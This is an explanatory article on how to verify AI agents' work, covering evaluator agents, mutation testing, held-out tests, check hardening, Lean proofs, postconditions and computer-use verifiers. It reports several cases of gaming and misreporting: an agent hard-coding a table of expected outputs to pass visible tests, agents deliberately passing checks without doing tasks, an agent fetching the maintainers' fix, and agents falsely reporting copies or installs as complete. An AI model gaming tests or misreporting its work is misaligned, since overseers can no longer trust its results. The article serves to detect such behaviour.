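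Anthropic compared this pipeline with a single agent by having each build the program for making video games, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked much as expected, and game characters appeared, but they did not respond to input. The link between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing visible in the application showed where. A check of the opening screen would have passed the application. In the pipeline's application the game was playable, although the character sank into a platform and could not get past a high wall.

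The pipeline cost over 20 times as much. The comparison used one run of each kind, and the pipeline also had a planner and worked in sprints, so the result does not show how much the evaluator contributed. Anthropic reports from the logs that the evaluator found specific departures from the contract and described them in enough detail for the generator to fix them without further investigation.

Making the evaluator this useful took considerable work. According to Anthropic, Claude is "a poor QA agent" without tuning. It approved work despite noticing faults, tested superficially, and missed bugs in edge cases. The developer read its logs for verdicts that differed from his own and changed the instructions accordingly. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

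Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, though separating the two did not remove the leniency. The minimum scores prevent an attractive design from compensating for a broken feature, but an evaluator can still score that feature too generously.

Anthropic reports no error rates for the tuned evaluator. Builders who tune one this way should measure its error rates on runs not used for tuning, including false rejections, since instructions to be more sceptical could cause more of them. A program can also check that the evaluator operated the application. An example in Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* checks which tools an agent called and fails it if it answered a question without using web search. A similar check for a tester would reject any pass if the tester took no browser actions after the last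 change to the code.

Criteria also influence the work if the generator can read them. In separate experiments on web design, Anthropic gave both agents the same four criteria, and even the first drafts were noticeably better than those from a model without them. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs converge on a similar look. Scores generally rose from round to round, yet the developer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Earlier versions are therefore worth keeping, especially where quality is a matter of taste.

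Anthropic later moved to Claude Opus 4.6, dropped the sprints, and had the evaluator test the application only after the generator had finished building. One run, to build a music production program that runs in a browser, took about four hours and cost $124. In the first round, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, although the specification required these features. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. A test that only clicked the button and checked its state would have passed. The evaluator could not judge the music, because Claude cannot hear. It should abstain on such a criterion and leave the check to a person.

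The evaluator found significant problems throughout the build when the generator ran on Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the generator could do more of the work reliably by itself, and Anthropic considers the evaluator an unnecessary expense for those parts. The evaluator still helped with the parts at the limit of the model's abilities. A builder can test whether a check is worth keeping with a new model by removing one component at a time and comparing the results. Anthropic adopted this method after first trying to cut many components at once, which worsened performance and left it unclear which of them had mattered.

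## Checking that the tests can detect a failure

Most of the layers described above depend on tests, and a passing test suite is evidence of good work only if bad work would have failed it. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by the ratio of the probability that a correct program passes to the probability that an incorrect one does. If every program passes the suite, the ratio is 1, and "200 tests passed" leaves the odds unchanged. Builders therefore need to check that the suite passes a solution they know is correct and fails solutions they know are incorrect.

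### Negative cases and tests that failed before the repair

The chess tests discussed earlier did not include an illegal move that the program had to refuse. Much larger suites can have the same gap. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes the whole GCC torture suite, a collection of over 900 C programs that developers use to test compilers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran the compiler on 299 further tests, and it passed 83.3%. It passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combine several features. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler has to reject. For instance, it accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so passing it was no evidence that the compiler could reject invalid ones.

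For repairs, the simplest negative case is the code before the change. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, uses it. According to the research institute Epoch AI, one group of the benchmark's tests fails because of the bug and should pass after the repair, while another group passed before and should still pass. A tester agent can likewise run each new test on the old code first. A test that also passes on the old code is no evidence that the repair worked, although it may show that nothing else broke.

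### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing extends this to faults that nobody has made yet. A tool makes small changes to the finished code, one at a time, and runs the test suite on each changed version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant "survives", so the suite does not detect that fault.

In the earlier delivery-charge example, orders over €50 ship free, other orders cost €5 to ship, express delivery always costs €12, and a negative total is an error.

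```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative total")
    if express:
        return 12
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order_ships_free():
    assert delivery_fee(80, False) == 0

def test_small_order_pays():
    assert delivery_fee(20, False) == 5
```

The function is correct and both tests pass. Here are ten planted faults:

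| Original | Planted fault | Do the two tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` | `total < 50` | Yes |
| `return 0` | `return 1` | Yes |
| `return 5` | `return 6` | Yes |
| `if express` | `if not express` | Yes |
| `total > 50` | `total >= 50` | No |
| `total > 50` | `total > 60` | No |
| `return 12` | `return 0` | No |
| The two lines about express delivery | Deleted | No |
| `total < 0` | `total <= 0` | No |
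| The two lines about negative totals | Deleted | No |

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of killed and surviving mutants combined. The score excludes equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. For example, if all totals are whole euros, no test can distinguish `total >= 51` from `total > 50`. The score here is 4 / (4 + 6) = 40%.

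Suppose half of the coder's programs are right, and the other half each contain one of these ten faults, all equally likely. Out of 100 programs, the suite would pass the 50 right ones and 30 of the 50 faulty ones, so 37.5% of its passes would be false. Without any testing, 50% of the released programs would be faulty, so "2 passed" is only weak evidence that a program is right. The suite's false acceptance rate of 60% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only ten faults. If they are a random sample of the faults that could occur, the 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%.

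The surviving mutants are more useful than the score because each one points to a missing test. Five more tests would kill all six: orders of €0, €50 and €51, an express order of €20, and an order with a negative total.

Even a score of 100% would not prove that the function is correct. Mutation changes only existing code, so it cannot reveal a rule that the coder forgot, such as a surcharge for islands. It also treats the current program as correct. If the coder had mistakenly written `>= 50` and the tester had copied the mistake into a test, changing the line to `> 50` would repair the function but make the test fail. The tool would then count the repair as a fault that the suite had caught.

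Mutation scores are still a better guide than coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, because a test can execute a line without checking its result. *Who Verifies the Builder?* summarises earlier research which found that coverage is not strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness once the suite's size is held constant, but that killing mutants does correlate with detecting real faults. Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, so it can accept a test that could never fail. Another Meta system, ACH, plants faults of a particular kind and then writes tests that catch them.

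*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out that simple changes, such as replacing one operator with another, often miss the variety of real faults. Language models can plant more realistic ones. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) gave a model a problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a faulty version that would still pass those tests. A larger test suite then checked whether the version was wrong. Finding each confirmed fault took fewer resources when the model saw the tests than when it did not.

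### Comparison with a trusted implementation

Differential testing uses a script to run the new program and a trusted one on the same inputs and compare the results. For the chess program, the script could generate thousands of random positions and compare the program's legal moves with those from an established chess library. This would cover castling, promotion and en passant, which the published totals for the first three moves do not. If the new program replaces an old one, the old program can serve as the trusted one, except where the user wants different behaviour.

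The comparison should ignore differences that the request allows, such as the order in which the program lists the moves. Any mistake in the trusted program also becomes an expected result, so one written by the same model as the new program is a poor choice.

Where no trusted implementation exists, a tester can instead check a relation between two results, a technique called metamorphic testing. For example, the number of legal moves in a chess position must stay the same when the board is mirrored from top to bottom and the colours are swapped, including whose turn it is and who may still castle. A program whose bishops move like rooks would also pass this check, so the check can only supplement other tests.

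### Tests that the worker never sees

A worker that can read the tests may produce work that passes them and does little else. *SpecBench* measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of the work. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a systems program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests, 59 per task on average, each covering one feature. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features. In the database task, visible tests cover joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test may require all three in one query. A reference implementation passes both suites, so it is possible to pass both.

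The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler, which has to translate any C program, but the visible tests covered only 46 known ones. The agent instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs of those programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

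The agent had also written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the drafts chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A pipeline that keeps whichever of several drafts passes the most tests can make the same choice. Choosing by the held-out score would avoid this, but the held-out tests would no longer be an independent check, and the builder would need a third suite for the final verdict.

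Such tables were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking", meaning the agent optimised for the tests at the expense of the goal. But an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, increased it by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed it on several others. More visible tests therefore cannot replace held-out ones.

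Larger programs need held-out tests most. The smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs was about 27 points higher for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest ones may do better than these figures suggest.

Held-out tests also lose their value if the tester reports every failed input to the worker, because after a few rounds the worker has in effect seen the suite. The tester can instead name the requirement that failed and withhold the inputs, or use new inputs each round.

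### What maintainers find in patches that pass

Both kinds of test in *SpecBench* came from the benchmark's developers. Two studies instead used the judgement of people who maintain real software.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 open-source projects. Each came with the project's older tests, an input that triggers the bug, and the tests the maintainers added with their fix. The agents did not see these added tests.

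| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

If the maintainers' tests are the ground truth, 44 of Opus 4.7's 112 patches failed. The crash check passed 33 of those 44, a false acceptance rate of 75%. The older tests did worse. They rejected only six patches, so they passed at least 38 of the 44.

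A bug in the programming language PHP shows what these checks missed. The function `range()` lists the values between two endpoints, but the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed. Le and colleagues compare two repairs that both stop the crash and pass the older tests. The maintainers' repair still accepts `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text and which PHP is supposed to handle, but the other repair rejects it with an error. The maintainers' test includes that call and checks that the result matches the expected list exactly.

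Surface criteria were also easier to improve than task criteria. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the projects, it stopped the crash in 92% of the 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 72%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose by only two patches, from 28% to 36%. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the tasks on another security benchmark, where a patch has to survive a single crashing input. It warns that some of these patches may only suppress the crash, and that the model may remember others from its training data.

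Le and colleagues also found that agents could get answers that should have been unavailable to them. One agent with web access fetched the maintainers' fix, and another found a nearly identical earlier fix in the project's version history. The second agent did what a sensible developer would do, but its result no longer showed how well it could repair the bug. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking anyone who quotes a pass rate whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, whether the score includes the maintainers' tests, what the prompt said about building and testing, and how timeouts were counted.

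In the other study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below.

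The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. Not every refusal means the tests wrongly accepted a patch. Some refused patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style, which matters if the request includes the project's coding standards but may not otherwise. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects gaps of this size to close quickly as models improve, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

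### Whether tests written by agents help

Most pipelines have no maintainers to write tests, so agents write them. *REAgent* (2026), which presents a system for resolving software issues, measured how often such tests are correct. It counted a generated test script as correct if its reproduction tests showed the original bug and passed after the official fix, and its regression tests passed both before and after the fix. By this standard, an average of 23% to 46% of test scripts were correct, compared with 13% when a model wrote tests without further guidance. More rounds of revision produced more correct tests.

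The developers nevertheless found that imperfect tests substantially improved the agents' repairs. A worker can run a wrong test, learn from it what the program does, and then discard it. But a tester that bases its verdict on the same test will reject good work or pass bad work. The improvement in repairs therefore does not show that a pass on those tests can be trusted.

Some test files can't detect a wrong result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes assertions, which compare a result with an expected value, from statements that only print a value. Printed values help an agent find a bug, but a file that only prints values ends without an error unless the program crashes. Writing and running such files also uses tokens and space in the agent's context.

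Better prompts may not improve the tests much. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared four prompts and ten model configurations on 100 Python classes. The choice of model affected the mutation score about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but still explained only about 2% of the variation. A builder can learn more from measuring the mutation score on their own code than from a general ranking of prompts or models.

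A builder can check whether agent-written tests help a particular pipeline by running the same tasks with and without those tests, then scoring both sets of results on held-out tests.

### Searching for gaps in a check and repairing them

Planted faults test whether a suite detects mistakes in the code. An agent can also produce something that isn't a solution at all but has every property that the check examines. In an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models to look for ways to pass without doing the task. They found at least one in 409 tasks, or 22%. The gaps between the tasks and their checks look familiar:

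| What the task required | What the check examined |
|---|---|
| A service that waits for a disk when the computer starts | Whether a line of text appears in the settings file |
| A list of network addresses taken from recorded traffic | The addresses in the final report |
| An independent copy of a disk image | Whether a file exists with the same contents |
| A program that shuts down its worker processes properly | Messages in a log |

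Zeng and colleagues then automated the repair of such checks. Their method first moves the check into a separate environment, which receives only the files that the task is supposed to produce. After that, it repeats a loop:

1. One agent reads the code of the check and tries to pass without doing the task. It has three attempts.
2. A judge model decides whether a passing attempt really left the task undone.
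3. If so, a second agent repairs the check or shortens the list of files that reach it.
4. The repair has to pass three tests. A reviewer confirms that the check has not become weaker or changed the task, all known valid solutions still pass, and a new agent that has seen neither the check nor a solution can still solve the task.
5. If the repair fails any of these, the second agent gets the reasons and tries again. If it succeeds, the next round starts from the repaired check.

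The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the first agent finds no further gap. Zeng and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench and tested the repaired checks with stronger models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of all attempts:

| State of the checks | Honest attempts that passed | Passed without doing the task, check's code hidden | Passed without doing the task, check's code visible |
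|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After the loop without step 4 | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Separation is the improvement that takes the least work, and it closed more than half of the gaps that Opus 5 found without reading the check's code. When the code was visible, separation alone barely helped, so the loop matters more in that case. Collecting up to 15 gaps and repairing them once was less effective than the loop, because a repair can leave or create gaps that only a new search finds.

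The repaired checks are still not secure. When Opus 5 could see their code, it found a way past 72% of them in at least one of three attempts, so builders should also hide the code from the worker. Zeng and colleagues selected tasks that Luna could both solve and pass without solving, so the table doesn't show how common such gaps are.

The loop cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on a set of automatically generated tasks, and $4.42 on tasks that involve optimising programs for graphics processors. These estimates leave out some calls to the judge and the reviewer. This is very little for a check that a pipeline will use hundreds of times, but if the pipeline will use it only once, a builder may prefer to do just the separation and have a person look at the result.

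### Stricter tests can reject valid work

Without step 4 (the last row of the table), the checks let slightly less bad work through, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Even with the full loop, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5% to 84.5% on the automatically generated tasks.

A check can accept every known solution and still reject a valid new one. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a command-line program that classifies images. After a repair, its check still accepted all 11 stored solutions. It then rejected a new agent's valid solution because it included a file that was not on the check's shortened list of allowed files. A later fix added the file to the list and kept the stricter checks. A collection of valid solutions should therefore contain different approaches and grow whenever someone finds a new one.

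Held-out tests can also be too narrow. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some maintainers' tests may check for more than a correct repair needs, in which case the 61% for Opus 4.7 is too low. METR, by contrast, found that the automated tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 problems, a small sample.

Sometimes the software that runs the tests records a correct repair as a failure. In one case, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework, and extended an existing test. The maintainers' test changed the same file, so the evaluation program could not insert it and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues report that such conflicts can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. They now restore the original test files before inserting the maintainers' version, and a pipeline should do the same.

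## Verification for mathematics, database actions, computer use and deployment

Checking code relies largely on layered tests, and in the robot tasks described earlier, the recorded positions of the objects established the outcome. Proofs, database entries and cited reports need other evidence, and each has its own surface criteria.

| Kind of work | Surface criterion | Evidence that settles the matter |
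|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The steps look consistent, or a proof checker accepts a formal version | A recalculation from the question, or an accepted formal proof of a statement that matches the question |
| Actions on databases and services | The call returned success, or the record exists | The state of the system, read back and compared with the request |
| Computer use | The method and the final answer look right | Screenshots from the whole run, compared with each requirement |
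| Deployment | The package imports, or a toy example runs | The real program, run on the finished machine |
| Factual answers | Every claim has a working link | A passage in the linked source that supports the whole claim |

### Mathematics

The check that takes the least work is to recalculate a result from the question, without using the worker's intermediate results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example where this exposes an error. A written proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 relies on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A tester can try several values with one line of Python. If two polynomials of degree three agree at four different values,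 they are equal everywhere.

Most proofs cannot be checked by recalculation alone. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof that contains no added axioms and no `sorry` (a marker for a missing proof), the formal statement is proved. Few other kinds of work offer such strong evidence of correctness. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question, or whether the formal proof matches the written one.

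When GPT-6 Astra was given the faulty proof above and asked for a Lean version that compiles, it found the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. A tester that relied on the Lean check would have passed the written proof even though it is wrong.

In research, machine-checked code can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and published Lean code with it. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean estimate needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They accept that the code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say it still needs ordinary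 peer review. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out useful checks on ordinary statements.

A mismatch between the formal statement and the question is more serious, because Lean may then certify the answer to a different question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the real line, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One Lean version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. This makes the formal statement false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could attain a maximum. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a model's translations changed the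 meaning in some way.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested a method for catching such mistranslations:

1. A model translates the statement into Lean, without a proof.
2. Lean compiles the translation. If it does not compile, it fails.
3. Two LLM judges from different developers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately compare the translation with the original and grade it from 0 to 10.
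4. The translation passes if both grades are at least 9.

An agent running GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of these translations, 198 compiled, and 131 of those passed the judges. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority confirmed 54 as mistranslations. Including the 29 that did not compile, at least 83 translations failed. A tester that only checked whether the translations compiled would have passed 54 of those 83 failures, a false acceptance rate of at least 65%.

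One of the 54 concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and therefore contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, so requiring both judges to agree prevented a false acceptance. A tester could also have found the error by trying a very small set.

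Access to Lean's error messages raised the number of translations that passed the judges from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges from 9 to 76. When an agent keeps repairing a translation until it compiles, the translation can stop matching the original statement. Long runs are a warning sign, since 83% of translations passed when the run took one or two steps, compared with 12% when it took 19 to 24.

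The method's passes are more reliable than its rejections. On a random sample from another system, reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 passes but only 10 of 13 rejections. False rejections matter more as the worker improves. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good work and wrongly passes 10% of bad work, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the work is bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% is bad. GPT-5.2 alone rejected 54 compiled translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a review by two newer models found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so their true error rate is unknown.

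The method does not examine the written proof, so a tester has to compare that proof with the formal version step by step. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a checklist for this, which covers whether both versions use the same objects, direction of implication and order of "for every" and "there exists". *LeanSide* (2026) checks written proofs with Lean's help. It reports a very low false-positive rate on incorrect and incomplete proofs, apparently meaning that it seldom passed them, but it also rejected 15 of 56 correct proofs.

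### Actions on databases and services

For an action such as recording an invoice, the misleading evidence is often the tool's response. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes several ways the response can differ from the real effect. A call can time out after the server has executed it, and a change can take a while to become visible. A service can also complete only part of an action and still report success.

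The remedy is to read the state back and test a postcondition, a statement about the state of the world that must be true after an action if the action succeeded. For the invoice, the published postcondition is

the row exists AND its invoice number is the requested one AND its amount is the requested one.

Suppose an agent must record invoice 1042 for €250, and the service creates the row but fails before writing the amount. A check that the row exists passes even though the full postcondition, which includes the amount, is not met.

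| What the database holds | "The row exists" | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| No row | Fails | Fails |
| Invoice 1042, no amount | Passes | Fails |
| Invoice 1042, €25 | Passes | Fails |
| Invoice 1042, €250 | Passes | Passes |

Even this postcondition is incomplete for the task in the experiment, which also requires a second record with the status RECORDED, so a builder would have to add a check for that record.

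Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use postconditions to decide whether an agent should repeat a call:

1. The agent sends the call with an idempotency key, a label that identifies the action. A server that supports such keys carries out the action only once, even if it receives the call again.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, the procedure ends.
3. If the response is ambiguous, for example because of a timeout, a verifier waits and then reads the state without changing anything.
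4. If the postcondition is true, the action succeeded. If the state is inconclusive, the verifier waits and reads again. If the postcondition is false, the agent repeats the call with the same key.
5. When the permitted attempts run out, the procedure reports a failure.

This procedure would still miss a partial write that the service reports as a success, because it reads the state only after an ambiguous response. It also reports a failure after the last repeated call without checking whether that call worked. A tester should therefore check the postcondition after every call, whatever the response.

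The experiment ran Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on a simulated service with two tasks, recording an invoice and activating a customer. The comparison agent repeated failed calls without checking. At the highest fault rates, checking before repeating a call raised the success rate for activating customers from 64% to 100% and reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. The invoice task almost always succeeded with either method, but the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. The reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of task and fault rate. In a separate test on activating customers, checking without repeating calls (80% success) did at least as well as checking and then repeating them (72%), so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

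The results also show that verification depends heavily on how the postcondition is worded. Activating a customer requires sending exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, every run counted as a success, even though a fifth of them had duplicate actions. The published postcondition for this task covers the customer's status and activation time, but not the number of messages. The duplicates may have been other actions, but a tester using this postcondition could not have determined whether they were welcome messages.

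### Reading the state until a deadline

Many services take time to finish an action, so a single read may come too early. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, borrow a solution from service-level agreements, which are contracts that state a measurable level of service. Their "execution-grounded completion contracts" cover one task each. They tested them on a live data service made up of several storage sites, with tasks such as copying a file to another site and confirming that it had arrived. The procedure is:

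1. Before the agent starts, an operator fills in a template with the required state and a deadline. For the copy, the file at the target site must have the expected number of bytes within 30 seconds.
2. While the agent works, a separate program reads the state every three seconds. The agent never sees the results.
3. The program finds the contract fulfilled, violated or undetermined. Undetermined is an abstention, for cases where it could not read enough of the state.
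4. The pipeline releases a report of completion only if the contract was fulfilled. Otherwise it looks for the cause. If the agent never made a valid request, it has to try again with the correct target. If the service is slow, the pipeline waits.
5. If the contract is still not fulfilled after three rounds or about two minutes, the task ends as "unverified".

Orzechowski and colleagues first ran seven models without this gate. In 23 of 56 ordinary copying tasks, the copy did not arrive in time. The agents reported completion in 21 of those 23 tasks, so nearly half of their 45 completion reports were false.

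Asking the agents to check their work would hardly have helped, because they had read something back in 20 of the 21 cases. In six, the read showed nothing at the target, and the agent reported success anyway. In five, the agent took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four it read the total size of a folder instead of the size of the file. In most of the others, the files arrived after the deadline. In some runs, the agent had given the site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call without reporting an error but transferred nothing.

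The recorded runs can also be used to compare several ways of deciding whether a task is complete, with the state observed up to the deadline as the standard.

| Basis for the decision | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Successful calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
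| Claude Sonnet 5 reading the trace | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One read of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge that read traces accepted no failures, but it also missed most of the successes, including all 40 successful deletions. A single read by a program worked well for copies but badly for deletions, possibly because a file can disappear from its folder while a site still holds its data.

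With the gate, the pipeline reported 109 of 112 copying tasks as complete and left the other three as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 reports, which puts the true rate of contradictions below 3.4% with 95% confidence. Half of the 112 tasks had an artificial delay that made the deadline impossible to meet, so many were completed late, and the record still shows the missed deadlines. For the two models billed separately, the gate added between 5% and 17% to model costs.

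The later readings tested the same condition as the gate, so they could not reveal a fault in that condition. A file with the right number of bytes but the wrong contents would pass. A checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, would catch this, but only if someone includes it in the contract.

In another comparison, the agents could read the condition and the deadline. Failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 tasks, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete. Sharing the criteria improves the work, but something other than the agents still has to judge whether a task is complete.

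### Computer use

An agent that operates websites produces a long series of screenshots, and a wrong result can be easy to miss when the method looks sensible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, but it chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. A human grader was at first inclined to accept the run because the method looked right.

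The Universal Verifier gives every run a process score and an outcome label. The process score measures how well the agent worked, as the points it earned divided by the points available. The outcome label is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because of a login page can earn a full process score even though the outcome is a failure. A pipeline should use the outcome label to decide whether a run passes and the process score to decide what to repair.

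The verifier works in six steps:

1. A model writes a rubric (a list of criteria with points) from the task alone, without seeing the run. Some criteria are conditional, for example when the user would accept ordinary blueberries if organic ones are sold out.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the most relevant ones for every criterion.
3. It extracts evidence from them and removes criteria whose conditions did not arise.
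4. It scores the rubric from the agent's actions and statements, then again with the screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
5. It searches the run for side effects that the user did not request, such as an extra item in the basket.
6. It decides the outcome and lists the agent's mistakes.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with human graders to the rubric. Early rubrics contained unstated requirements. For a request to find a concert and songs by its artists, one rubric also required ticket information and web links. Other rubrics penalised a single mistake several times. When one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done, much as tests written from faulty code can repeat its faults.

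The comparison with two older verifiers used 140 runs labelled by the researchers' experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. These are the error rates for the outcome, measured against the human labels.

| Verifier and model | False acceptance, own experts | False rejection, own experts | False acceptance, outside annotators | False rejection, outside annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
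| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs than the older designs did with the same model, so its advantage does not come only from GPT-5.2. The 8% figure is the safer estimate of its false acceptance rate, because Rosset and colleagues used the 140 runs while developing the verifier. The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

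They conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.53 to 0.57. The outside annotators' first judgements, made before they saw the verifier's reasoning, support this less well. Agreement was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. After reading the reasoning, they changed about a sixth of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights, as with the Porsche. But people can also defer to a detailed argument, so the later judgements are not fully independent of the verifier.

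The verifier also needs many model calls, about 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. It can judge only what appeared on the screen. A confirmation page is good evidence of an order, but if the builder has access to the order database, checking a postcondition there is more direct and takes less computation.

### Deployment

An agent can install software incompletely and still pass easy checks, such as importing a package or running a small example. In one *DeployBench* task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning a language model by training only a small number of parameters. It installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The AdaLoRA paper's real experiment failed immediately because the agent had not installed another library that the experiment needed.

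The benchmark's developers wrote a hidden check for each of the 51 tasks as follows:

1. They installed the software by hand on a clean machine, to confirm that it could work and to learn what it needed.
2. They chose one of the paper's experiments and shortened it, keeping the parts that depend on the main components. For AdaLoRA, the check trains the real model for three steps on 64 examples.
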